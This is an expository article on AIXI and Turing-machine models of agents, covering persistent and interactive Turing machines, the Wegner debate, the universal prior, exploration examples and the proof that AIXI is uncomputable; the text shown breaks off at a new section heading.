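# AIXI and Turing-machine models of an agent: interaction, improvement and self-modification

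## Turing machines and the agent–environment loop

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, a system that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though no computer can calculate its choices exactly. AIXI acts, its environment responds, and this repeats for as long as AIXI runs. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, instead receives its whole input before it starts and delivers a result when it stops.

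This difference concerns when input arrives and what that input depends on. It has little to do with computing power, since every hypothesis AIXI weighs about its surroundings is itself a program for a Turing machine. The same issue arises in related models, including programs that rewrite themselves and agents whose own computation is part of the world they act on. It also affects what "a better agent" can mean and whether an agent can change itself at all.

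### Input, run, halt, output

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine with a tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. There is no limit on the length of the tape or the number of steps.

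The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a machine that adds two numbers with six rules. It represents a number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 is written as four ones, a zero and five ones. The head starts at the left end and erases the first one. It then moves right to the zero and overwrites it with a one, which joins the two rows. Finally, it returns to the left end, erases another one and halts, leaving eight ones, which represent 7.

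A Turing machine computes a function if, for every input written on its tape, it halts with the function's value on the tape. A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it, however long the run takes. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, the computable functions are all the functions that any step-by-step procedure could compute.

A batch model fixes the whole input in advance and takes the output when the machine halts. For decades this was a fair picture of actual computers. According to *When Turing Meets Milner* in ERCIM News, that changed in the 1970s, when terminals let people interact with the machine directly.

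Turing also showed that one machine can simulate any other. A machine's table of rules is finite, so one can encode it as a string of symbols and write it on a tape. A universal Turing machine reads this description, followed by an input, and reproduces step by step what the described machine would do with that input. In modern terms, the description is a program. Programs can be compared by their length in bits. A program is also data on the tape, so a running program can in principle overwrite itself.

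The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine, started on a given input, will ever halt. No Turing machine can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, we could use it to build a machine that halts on its own description exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction.

Besides "automatic" machines, which do batch computation, Turing's paper briefly mentions "choice machines", which stop at certain points and cannot continue until an external operator picks one of several moves. Turing then dealt only with automatic machines.

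### A number to factor and a car to drive

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), a paper about programs that rewrite themselves after proving that the rewrite is useful, begins its technical part by distinguishing two kinds of problem. Many traditional computer science problems need just one input at the beginning, such as a large integer to factor. In other problems, such as controlling a robot, an initially unknown environment keeps sending new inputs and feedback.

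A program that factors an integer receives all its input at the start, and nothing it does while running changes that integer. When a program drives a car, how it turns the wheel now affects what the camera shows one second later.

In an interactive model, inputs and outputs alternate, so that later inputs can depend on earlier outputs. Receiving input bit by bit is not enough. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* illustrates this with a car that has to drive itself from work to home. A controller with a live camera can react to the road, unlike one that computes all its steering before departure. If the camera is replaced with a videotape of the road, in its suggested variation, the car will usually go wrong because the pictures no longer depend on the steering, even though they still arrive one after another.

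The same paper places interactive computation outside the Church–Turing thesis. This is right in a narrow sense, because the thesis is about functions on finite strings and a drive home is not such a function. It does not follow that an interactive machine could solve the halting problem. The encyclopedia entry on Turing machines describes the debate over such claims in the early 2000s as rather fierce. The agent model behind AIXI needs only ordinary Turing machines to set up its interaction.

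Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives another reason to distinguish the two sorts of problem. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state exactly. His agent model is an attempt to state them exactly.

### The loop

In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For the car, the action might be a small turn of the wheel and the observation the next camera frame, with a reward of 1 for each second spent in lane and −100 for a collision.

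The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, written a₁e₁a₂e₂…, where a is an action and e is a percept. A policy is a function from histories to the next action, or to probabilities of actions. The environment is whatever produces the next percept, given the history and the latest action, and it may involve chance. A percept may depend on something the agent did a million cycles earlier, whereas textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to what comes next.

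The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards, or the expected sum if the rewards are random or the agent is uncertain about them. The agent's horizon is how far ahead this sum extends. In the simplest version, the agent has a fixed lifetime of m cycles and the sum includes every reward in that lifetime.

Hutter models the loop as two Turing machines. Each has its own work tape and writes to a separate tape that the other reads. In cycle k, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept before cycle k + 1 begins. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. The setup is symmetric except for reward, which the environment gives to the agent. Hutter's practical reason is that people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round.

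The loop reduces to a batch problem when the environment is a known, deterministic program and the lifetime and the sets of possible actions and percepts are all finite. Hutter observes that one can then find the best policy by examining every possible behaviour beforehand. The environment's program is the single input and a complete list of actions is the output, so driving becomes a problem of the same form as factoring. If the environment is unknown or random, a list of actions drawn up in advance will generally do worse than a policy that responds to percepts.

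### Simplicity as program length

An agent that does not know its environment needs to weigh the possible environments before it has any evidence. AIXI, which chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, bases these weights on the length of programs. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s and is easiest to see when the only task is to continue a sequence.

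Suppose a device has printed ten zeros. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two programs that fit this record equally well. One prints 0 forever. The other prints ten zeros and then 1 forever, and is longer because it needs a counter and a test. Suppose, for illustration, that the short program takes 20 bits and the long one 30. The universal prior gives a program of l bits the weight 2 to the power minus l, so the weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of another zero would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 appeared instead, the short program would be ruled out and the long one would get all the weight.

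The weights are less arbitrary than they may look. Toss a fair coin for every bit, and any particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2 to the power minus l. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* the prior probability of a string x is accordingly the chance that a universal Turing machine, fed with coin flips, prints something that begins with x. As a formula:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

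The sum includes every program p whose output begins with x, except those that only add unread bits to a shorter program. A string therefore scores well if a short program prints it or if many programs do.

In the agent's case, the programs must read actions and return percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state the resulting condition that the universal machine may read actions only up to step t before it produces the percept of step t. A program in which turning the wheel left always takes the car left is then fairly short. A program in which turning the wheel left takes the car left a thousand times, and right from then on, is longer and starts with less weight, although the first thousand left turns cannot distinguish the two.

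A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Neth points out that on a suitably odd universal machine, the program that switches from zeros to ones is shorter than the one that prints only zeros, so an agent using that machine would expect a 1 after ten zeros. Defenders of the prior reply that any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter program. The length of the shortest program for a given string therefore differs between two machines by at most a constant, and predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. This is true, but a constant of a few hundred bits, negligible after a million observations, can determine the prediction after ten. Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice. Neth also objects that real systems could use only computable approximations to the prior, and these do not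 always converge.

M(x) has to be approximated because of the halting problem. Computing it exactly would require knowing which of the programs still running will eventually print x, and no general method can determine this. One can instead run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but there is no general way to know how close it is. M(x) is therefore limit computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to it, but without any signal that they have converged.

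### Three questions for any model of an agent

A machine may receive all its input before it runs, like an integer to factor, or in stages that depend on what it has already done, like the view from a car it is driving. Some models receive no outside input once they have started.

In Hutter's loop, the environment waits for the agent to act, so the time the agent spends choosing an action, whether a microsecond or a billion years, doesn't affect the next percept. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) uses the term "interaction step" instead of "time step" to make clear that these are not steps of computation. A model that counts computation time has to represent how the environment changes while the agent computes, as when a car keeps moving while its controller chooses an action.

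In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two machines that cannot access each other's work tapes, so the environment can reward or mislead the agent but cannot overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. An agent that is separate from its environment in this way is dualistic, while an embedded agent's own computation is part of the environment it acts on. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is also dualistic because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI itself is not, so none of them can contain it. A program on a physical computer is not separate from its environment. A memory fault can alter it, and so can its own actions if they can affect the disk where it is stored.

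## Persistent Turing machines: adding interaction to a Turing machine

An ordinary Turing machine starts every run from scratch. If it has just added 3 and 4, that sum doesn't affect what it does with the next pair of numbers. A persistent Turing machine keeps the contents of its work tape from one run to the next, which is nearly all the model needs to be interactive. Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, calls it a minimal extension of the Turing machine and suggests it as a model for single-user databases and intelligent agents.

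### One computation after another

The machine has three tapes: an input tape that it can only read, an output tape that it can only write, and a work tape for everything else. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner (2001), in *Turing Machines, Transition Systems, and Interaction*, describe its operation in macrosteps, each of which is a complete, ordinary computation. The environment puts a new string on the input tape, and the machine begins in its start state with a blank output tape, runs until it halts, and leaves its answer on the output tape. Each macrostep starts this way, but the work tape still holds whatever the previous macrostep left there. The work tape is blank before the first macrostep, and only it carries information from one macrostep to the next.

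This goes on forever unless some macrostep never halts. In that case, by convention, the machine enters a special divergence state and outputs a special symbol for that input and all later ones.

The record of a whole run is an interaction stream, an infinite sequence of input–output pairs. A machine has many possible streams because the environment may supply any inputs. The definition also allows nondeterministic machines, whose rules sometimes permit more than one move, so the same inputs can lead to different streams.

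One example is an answering machine that accepts three commands. "Record" adds a message to the work tape, "play" copies the work tape to the output, and "erase" wipes the work tape.

| Input | Output | Work tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| record "call Ana" | ok | call Ana |
| play | call Ana | call Ana |
| record "buy milk" | ok | call Ana, buy milk |
| play | call Ana, buy milk | call Ana, buy milk |
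| erase | ok | blank |
| play | nothing | blank |

The machine receives the input "play" three times and gives a different output each time. A function gives only one output for each input, so no function of the current input alone can describe this machine. A function of the current input and work tape can describe it, as can a function of the list of inputs so far.

### What persistence adds

In a longer paper with the same title, Goldin, Smolka and colleagues (2004) prove that persistent machines are more expressive than amnesic ones, which start every macrostep with a blank work tape. A persistent machine can imitate an amnesic one by wiping its work tape at the start of each macrostep. The 2001 paper uses a latch to show that amnesic machines can't imitate every persistent machine. The latch first outputs 1, then always outputs the first bit of the previous input. If the inputs are 1,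 0, 0, 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 0, 0.

The latch therefore answers 0 with 0 in the third macrostep. Suppose an amnesic machine could produce the same streams. All its macrosteps start under the same conditions, so it could also answer 0 with 0 in the first one, which the latch never does. This rules out nondeterministic amnesic machines too. The same argument works for the answering machine. An amnesic machine that could ever answer "play" with "call Ana" could do so before anyone had recorded a message.

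The other main result of the 2004 paper is that persistent Turing machines and interactive transition systems correspond one to one, if one ignores how the states are labelled. An interactive transition system has a set of states, including an initial state, and a set of transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another in response to an input string and produces an output string. Some program must be able to list all the transitions except those into divergence.

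A persistent Turing machine can be translated into a transition system whose states are the work-tape contents the machine can reach and whose transitions are its macrosteps. The latch becomes a system with three states: blank, 0 and 1. The answering machine has infinitely many states, one for each possible recording, although its table of rules is finite. Erkens points out in *The Turing machine model extended with interaction* that the transition system need not be computable. Determining whether an input leads to divergence would require determining whether a macrostep halts.

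Persistence also makes machines harder to tell apart. The 2001 paper considers counters that ignore their inputs, output 1 a fixed number of times and then output 0 forever. A counter that switches after 1,000 outputs and one that switches after 1,001 have the same first 1,000 outputs, so a test of that length cannot distinguish them. A similar pair exists for any length of test. For amnesic machines, it is enough to compare the possible outputs for single inputs.

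Even all finite tests together may not distinguish two nondeterministic persistent machines. For example, one machine might pick a finite number, output that many 1s and then output 0 forever. A second machine can do the same but can also output 1 forever. Both can produce exactly the same finite records, and they differ only in the infinite stream of 1s.

By analogy with the Church–Turing thesis, Goldin, Smolka and colleagues propose that persistent Turing machines capture the intuitive notion of sequential interactive computation. This hypothesis cannot be proved because it concerns an informal idea. It also leaves the environment almost unspecified, since the inputs may be any strings. *Topological Interpretation of Interactive Computation* (2019) returns to the hypothesis and proposes a topological model of the environment to go with the machine.

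The persistent machine receives no reward, so the model has no measure of whether one machine is better than another. A machine's table of rules never changes, but its behaviour can change a great deal, because a universal machine can keep a program on its work tape and rewrite that program during one macrostep for use in the next.

### Wegner's claim

Peter Wegner, a co-author of the 2001 paper, had already made a much larger claim for interaction in *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (Wegner, 1996). He argued that the behaviour of interaction machines, which are Turing machines with added input and output actions, cannot be reduced to that of Turing machines. His informal evidence was that a Turing machine cannot handle events that occur while it is computing. His formal evidence was that no finite tape can represent an interaction machine's input stream, since an adversary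 can always extend the stream beyond what is on the tape.

Wegner applied the claim even to a machine that only repeats its input. Such a machine can play chess against two masters at once by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. Unless the games are drawn, it will win one of them, although it has no chess program. Wegner concluded that its behaviour is richer than that of a Turing machine because it uses the intelligence of its environment. But the masters choose every move, so the example shows that a simple machine can be part of a system that plays well. It gives no reason to think that the machine computes anything difficult.

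In a later, stronger version of the claim, Goldin and Wegner's *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* takes "more expressive" to mean that interactive agents can solve a larger set of computational problems than Turing machines can. Aaronson's post *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine* parodies the argument and calls it a simple misunderstanding.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, state what it would take to overthrow the Church–Turing thesis. At a minimum, a new kind of machine would have to decide some problem for which a Turing machine can confirm every "yes" but not every "no". The halting problem is an example, because running a program can show that it halts but cannot in general show that it never will. It would also have to be possible, at least in principle, to build the machine. A persistent Turing machine does not meet the first condition.

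They also point out that Turing saw no need for a new class of machine. In 1950 he proposed testing a machine's intelligence through a typed conversation, which is interactive, and he specified an ordinary digital computer for the test.

Their most direct argument uses a teletype that records every keystroke on paper tape. Suppose people teach a computer through this teletype throughout its working life. Afterwards, someone feeds the complete tape to a second, identical computer with the same initial program. The second computer goes through the same states and gives the same outputs, even though all of its input existed before it started.

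Cockshott and Michaelson then show how to turn an ordinary three-tape Turing machine into a persistent one. They replace each transition to the halt state with a transition to the start state. The machine marks the end of its output, leaves its work tape unchanged and reads more characters from the input tape. The result is still a Turing machine, though it never stops, so they conclude that persistent machines are a subclass of Turing machine programs.

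This shows that the rules need no new kind of instruction. It leaves open whether someone wrote all the further characters beforehand or is writing them in response to the machine's outputs.

### From an interactive machine to a function

A machine that never halts does not compute a function in the usual sense, so it helps to state the reduction one answer at a time. Suppose a deterministic persistent machine has received the inputs i₁, i₂, …, iₙ. An ordinary Turing machine can find its latest output as follows:

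1. Start with the whole list of inputs on the tape and an empty area that stands for the work tape.
2. Run the persistent machine's rules on i₁ until they halt. Keep the contents of the work area and discard the output.
3. Do the same with i₂, starting from the work area as i₁ left it, and continue in this way through the list.
4. After the run on iₙ, print its output and halt.

In symbols, let S be the function that a single macrostep computes. It takes an input and a work tape and returns an output and a new work tape:

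(oₙ, tₙ) = S(iₙ, tₙ₋₁), where t₀ is blank.

Applying S repeatedly gives oₙ = F(i₁, …, iₙ). Since S is computable, so is F. If a macrostep never halts, neither does the simulation, and F has no value for those inputs. For a nondeterministic machine, a similar procedure lists the possible outputs.

For the answering machine, F maps the list *record "call Ana", play* to "call Ana" and the list *record "call Ana", erase, play* to the empty string. The different answers to "play" are consistent because the two lists are different inputs to F.

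The translation also works in reverse. For any computable function of input lists, there is a persistent machine that saves every input on its work tape and applies the function to the full list each time. Interaction therefore doesn't make any new functions computable. If a persistent machine could solve the halting problem, so could F, and therefore an ordinary Turing machine.

The reduction can add unnecessary work, though this doesn't affect what is computable. If the ordinary machine starts over for every answer, it needs 1 + 2 + … + n macrosteps to give n answers. For 1,000 answers this is 500,500 macrosteps, compared with 1,000 for the persistent machine.

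F is close to a policy in the agent model, which is a function from histories to actions. A history also contains the agent's own past actions, but a deterministic agent can recompute those from its percepts. AIXI applies the same idea to the environment, since its hypotheses are programs that read actions in order and return percepts.

### Where the inputs come from

F gives an answer for every possible list of inputs, but it does not determine which list will occur. Suppose someone plays the messages on the answering machine and erases them only if one of them is "call Ana". The next input then depends on the last output, so writing down the full list of inputs before the session starts requires a model of both the person and the machine.

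The paper-tape argument has the same limitation. The tape could be recorded only because the first computer took part in a live session, and it works for the second computer only because the two are identical. If the second computer ran a different program and played something else, the tape would still contain the command to erase, just as the videotape shows the same road whichever way the car turns.

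When the other party is a known program, one can simulate both sides together. Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg (2011) study a suitable model in *Reactive Turing Machines*. Erkens explains that a reactive Turing machine can send or receive a symbol over a channel in a single step of computation, whereas a persistent machine exchanges whole strings between macrosteps. Two reactive machines can run side by side, each serving as the other's environment. To an outside observer, their exchanges look like silent internal steps.

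If the other party is a person or an unknown process, F remains computable, but no simulation of the machine alone can produce the conversation. Cockshott and Michaelson are therefore right about computability. Wegner is right that a program with a fixed list of inputs cannot do the job of one that receives its inputs live, but wrong to describe this as greater computing power. *Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (2012) states more accurately that persistent machines extend computing to things that are not functions of single strings, without making any noncomputable function computable.

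Live input also brings in information, and Cockshott and Michaelson grant Wegner's distinction "some practical validity" to the extent that it reflects this. They consider a computer with a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits (64 kilobytes), and they measure information by the length of the shortest program that would produce the data. They estimate that without input, the disk and everything the computer sends out can never contain more than about 2¹⁹ bits of information, however large the disk is. A keyboard or a network connection removes this limit.

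Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin later made the strongest claim, in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, that interaction machines can accept any language (any set of finite strings). Their proof uses an infinite chain of simple components, one for each string in the language. Each component accepts its own string and passes every other string to the next component, so a string in the language eventually reaches the component that accepts it.

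This works for any language, but only because the chain already lists all the language's members. An infinite lookup table would accept the same language. No Turing machine can list the programs that never halt, for example, so no program could determine which component to add next for that set. Each component is trivial, but the choice of components contains noncomputable information. The machine also doesn't interact with an outside environment, since it receives its one input at the beginning, as Wegner and his co-authors acknowledge.

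### How a machine can be interactive

Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, attribute much of the dispute to an ambiguity in "more expressive". A more expressive model may be one that computes more functions, in the narrow sense, or one that describes more of the phenomena one wants to model, in the broad sense. They read Wegner in the broad sense, which makes his claim compatible with the Church–Turing thesis. This is a fair defence of persistent Turing machines, but it fits less well with the claim about a larger set of computational problems. It also cannot justify the proof about arbitrary languages, which is explicitly about what machines can accept.

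*We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* accepts that Turing machines can compute every computable function and proposes no machine that can compute more. It argues that the way a standard Turing machine operates is too narrow a basis for exploring what computing systems can do.

Martin and colleagues also criticize both sides because even a correct proof that an interactive model is equivalent to a Turing machine does not explain how a machine can be interactive. They discuss a model by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann in which the machine reads the symbols at its input ports at every step. To do this, a real machine must be able to wait for data and react when they arrive, either by letting outside events interrupt it or by repeatedly checking for new values. The formal model assumes this ability without explaining it.

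They borrow an example from the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who imagines a Turing machine made of steel and rubber, with a head so worn that it tears the paper tape. The table of rules implies that the result will be wrong, but predicting what will happen requires knowing how the parts fit together. Similarly, knowing that a broken laptop is formally equivalent to a universal Turing machine is not enough to repair it.

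This complaint does not affect the reduction to F, which concerns only which outputs belong to which inputs. But in the persistent model, as in Hutter's loop, the next input arrives only after the machine has finished answering the last one. Real devices also have to handle inputs that arrive sooner. If a second call comes in while an answering machine is still playing a message, the machine must interrupt the playback, store the call or lose it.

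## AIXI: choosing actions under a universal prior

Unlike a persistent Turing machine, the agent in Hutter's loop receives rewards, so its outputs can be better or worse. AIXI is a rule for picking the best output. To derive it, Hutter starts with an agent that knows its environment and only has to plan, then replaces that knowledge with the universal prior.

### Planning in a known environment

Suppose the agent knows the probability of every percept, given any history and action. It can then work out how much reward to expect by starting from the end of its life and going backwards. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the percept that follows and r the reward in that percept. Let V be the highest expected sum of rewards from now until the last cycle, m. Then:

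V(h, a) = Σ{e} P(e | h, a) · (r + V(hae))

V(h) = max{a} V(h, a)

After cycle m, V is 0. The first line averages over what the environment might do, and the second picks the action with the highest average.

An agent has two cycles left in front of a closed gate. Knocking gives no reward but opens the gate half the time. Entering an open gate gives a reward of 1, and staying put always gives 0.3. In the last cycle, the agent can get 1 if the gate is open and 0.3 if it is closed. Knocking first therefore has an expected total reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, compared with 0.6 for staying put twice. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would stay put.

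Knocking is better only because the agent can see whether the gate has opened. If the agent had to choose both actions beforehand, knocking and then entering would be worth 0.5, and the best plan would be to stay put twice.

This kind of search is called expectimax. With two actions and two percepts per cycle, ten cycles have 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million. But if the probabilities are computable and everything else is finite, a program can do the calculation to any desired accuracy.

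Hutter uses a series of chess games in which only a win earns a reward to show why the agent should add up all future rewards. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play very badly, and he thinks it would still do so if it also got points for pieces.

### From one environment to all programs

The probabilities in the recursion may arise because the environment is random or because it follows fixed rules that the agent doesn't know. Hutter points out that the calculation is the same in both cases. An agent that is unsure which of several environments it is in can therefore treat its uncertainty as chance, which makes it possible to extend the recursion to an unknown environment.

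AIXI gives each candidate environment a weight. Whenever a percept arrives, it drops the candidates that would have produced a different one and rescales the remaining weights so that they add to 1. The probability of a percept is then the total weight of the remaining candidates that would produce it.

AIXI's candidates are all the programs that read actions and return percepts, and a program of l bits starts with weight 2^(−l). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist who keeps narrowing down the programs that fit the data. Percepts include rewards, so each program is also a hypothesis about what the agent is supposed to achieve. AIXI can therefore learn the rules of chess, and that winning is good, without being told, though it may lose many games first.

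A mixture of deterministic programs can represent random noise, such as a series of coin flips. Suppose a program of c bits prints whatever bits follow it on its tape. To print n particular bits, it needs a tape of c + n bits, which has weight 2^−(c+n). There are 2ⁿ such tapes, one for each possible result of n coin flips, and together they have weight 2^−c. Each tape is a deterministic program that prints a different sequence, and their combined prediction gives the next bit an equal chance of being 0 or 1.

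Hutter shows in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment. The total expected squared error over all cycles stays below ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for the environment, plus a constant. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is roughly 700 plus the constant, however long the agent runs.

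This result concerns predictions about the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions about actions the agent never tries. This matters a great deal because the agent has to choose what to do.

### The formula from the inside out

Hutter calls the mixture ξ, the Greek letter xi, which gives AIXI the second half of its name. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) he writes the whole agent in one line. In the notation used here, its action in cycle k is:

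aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{eₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−length of q)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum includes every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ, where U is the universal machine that runs the programs.

One complete life of the agent consists of actions a₁ to aₘ and percepts e₁ to eₘ. Everything before cycle k has already happened, and the rest is one possible future. The sum includes only programs q that would return exactly these percepts in response to these actions, so it excludes any program that contradicts the actual history. AIXI needs no separate rule for learning, because a longer history excludes more programs.

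**Weights.** Each remaining program contributes 2 to the power minus its length. Without actions, this sum would be Solomonoff's M(x).

The formula multiplies the total weight by the sum of the rewards from cycle k to cycle m in this future. It leaves out earlier rewards because no action can change them now. Each Σ{e} then adds up the results for all the percepts that might arrive in its cycle.

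**Actions.** Each max{a} takes the value of the action with the highest total. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will have seen eₖ before it chooses aₖ₊₁, just as it sees the gate before deciding whether to enter. If all the maxima came first, the formula would give a fixed list of actions, which is the batch version of the problem. At the far left, "arg max" returns the best action instead of its value.

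The weights in the formula don't add up to 1. To get proper probabilities, one would divide them by the total weight of all programs that fit the history. This total is the same for every action available in cycle k, so Hutter leaves out the division.

He also gives a second version, which he proves equivalent. For each policy that fits the history, AIXI runs the policy against every program that fits the history and adds up the future rewards, each multiplied by the program's weight. It then takes the next action of the policy with the highest total. These policies are hypothetical, and AIXI's own rule for choosing among them never changes, however much its behaviour does.

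*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) distinguishes model-based agents, which learn how the environment works and then plan, from model-free agents, which learn more directly what to do. AIXI is model-based. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a model-free counterpart, AIQI, which uses a similar mixture to predict the reward that will follow an action, without predicting individual percepts.

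### Why the programs must be chronological

Hutter requires the machine U in the expression U(q, a₁…aₘ) to be chronological, so it reads actions only up to step t before it emits the percept of step t. The expression lists all the actions together, and without this requirement the first percept could depend on the last action. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the same condition in terms of probabilities. If two sequences of actions agree up to step t, the percepts up to step t must have the same probabilities under both.

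The formula would give wrong answers if programs did not have to be chronological. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle if the second action is going to be R, and 0.5 if it is going to be L. It gives no reward in the second cycle, so no run can yield more than 1 in total. But the formula sums over the possible first percepts and maximizes over the second action separately for each one. The maximizing action is R after a reward of 1 and L after a reward of 0.5. Both combinations match the program's output, so the formula would add their rewards and value the program at 1.5. With a chronological program, the first action already determines the first percept, so only one first percept can contribute to the sum.

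The programs also assign no probability to the actions. Leike and Hutter stress that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. AIXI's decision to turn left, for example, is therefore not evidence about the world, and only the percept that follows can rule out a program.

### When trying something new is worth it

To see how the formula handles exploration, suppose only two programs fit the history, with lengths of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after normalising. Of the two available actions, L gives a reward of 0.5 in both programs, while R gives 0 in the shorter program and 1 in the longer one.

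Always playing L yields a total reward of 0.5m over a horizon of m steps. The agent never learns which program is correct, because both programs respond to L in the same way.

Playing R once settles the question. With probability 0.8 it pays 0, and the agent plays L for the remaining m − 1 steps. With probability 0.2 it pays 1, and the agent continues with R until the end. The expected total is:

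0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2 × m = 0.6m − 0.4

| Horizon m | Always L | R first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

When the agent tries R, it loses 0.5 with probability 0.8, an expected loss of 0.4, and the information is worth 0.1 for each step of the horizon. The two plans therefore tie at m = 4, and AIXI explores from m = 5 without any bonus for curiosity. Delaying R doesn't help, because each L played before the first R leaves one less step in which to use the information.

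Here too the gain depends on reacting to percepts. A fixed list of actions loses 0.3 on average for every R it contains, so an agent that had to commit to a list would always play L, whatever the horizon.

For programs of other lengths with the same payoffs, exploring is worth it if the horizon m is greater than 2 to the power of the difference in length in bits. The difference here is 2 bits, so m must be greater than 4. If it were 10 bits, the agent would need a horizon of more than 1,024 steps.

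This makes the choice of universal machine a bigger problem than it is for prediction. A predictor with a bad prior eventually gets the data to correct it, but the agent in the example gets no such data as long as it plays L. If an awkward programming language made the second program 300 bits longer than the first, the agent would try R only if its horizon were longer than 2³⁰⁰ steps.

Hutter expected a long enough horizon and a general enough prior to remove most problems of balancing exploration against known rewards. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) summarises later results by Leike, Hutter and Orseau showing that AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour under some universal priors. Genewein and colleagues note that exploring too much can be as suboptimal as exploring too little, and that AIXI strikes the best balance only on average over its own prior.

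The horizon must also be chosen, and Hutter calls this the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. An agent that always looks exactly three steps ahead would play L forever in the example, even if it never died. One alternative is to discount rewards by a constant factor per cycle, but this also effectively limits how far ahead the agent looks. Another is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing because people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived.

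### One life and no resets

Hutter assumes that some computable probability distribution generates AIXI's percepts. This is a weak assumption because it covers any environment that a computer could simulate, including a random one. He also assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts, bounded nonnegative rewards, and a finite horizon.

AIXI also does not make the textbook Markov assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. It uses the complete history as its state, and since a history only gets longer, no state occurs twice.

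Many standard learning methods depend on seeing the same state repeatedly. Leike points out that this is already infeasible when the state is a video game screen of millions of pixels. Hutter has in mind percepts of about 2¹⁶ bits and a lifetime of up to 2³² (about four billion) cycles. There would be about 2^65,536 possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent could see only a tiny fraction of them.

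AIXI also cannot start over, so a mistake in the first cycle may affect all the others. In an example that Hutter calls HeavenHell, the agent's first action decides whether it gets a reward of 1 in every cycle or 0 in every cycle. The good choice is action 0 in one environment and action 1 in the other. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so whatever it does first is catastrophic in one of them.

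The possibility of such traps also changes the L/R example. Suppose that in the shorter program, playing R not only gives a reward of 0 but makes every later reward 0 as well. Trying R first is then worth 0.2m, compared with 0.5m for always playing L, so AIXI would never try R, however long its horizon. This is sensible if the shorter program is right, but if the longer one is right, AIXI misses half of the available reward and never learns that it did.

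Finally, AIXI has unlimited computation for searching all futures and all programs in every cycle. No program can carry out this calculation, however fast it runs.

### No program can compute AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. They do this by constructing an environment that works against the agent.

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. An environment could then run that program in each cycle to find AIXI's action. It gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes the same action, and reward 1 forever after the agent first takes a different one. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture.

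In this environment, AIXI always does what AIXI would do, so it gets 0 every time. Since its predictions about its own course of action converge to the truth, the average reward it expects falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. But a different action would be worth at least w, because an environment in which that action yields a reward of 1 from then on has weight at least w. AIXI should therefore have chosen the different action, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's policy.

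The best policy for a single fixed lifetime is technically computable. Only finitely many policies differ within that lifetime, so the best one fits into a finite table, and some program contains this table. Leike and Hutter therefore ask whether one program could give the best policy for any lifetime it receives as input, and the answer is no.

### How close a program can get

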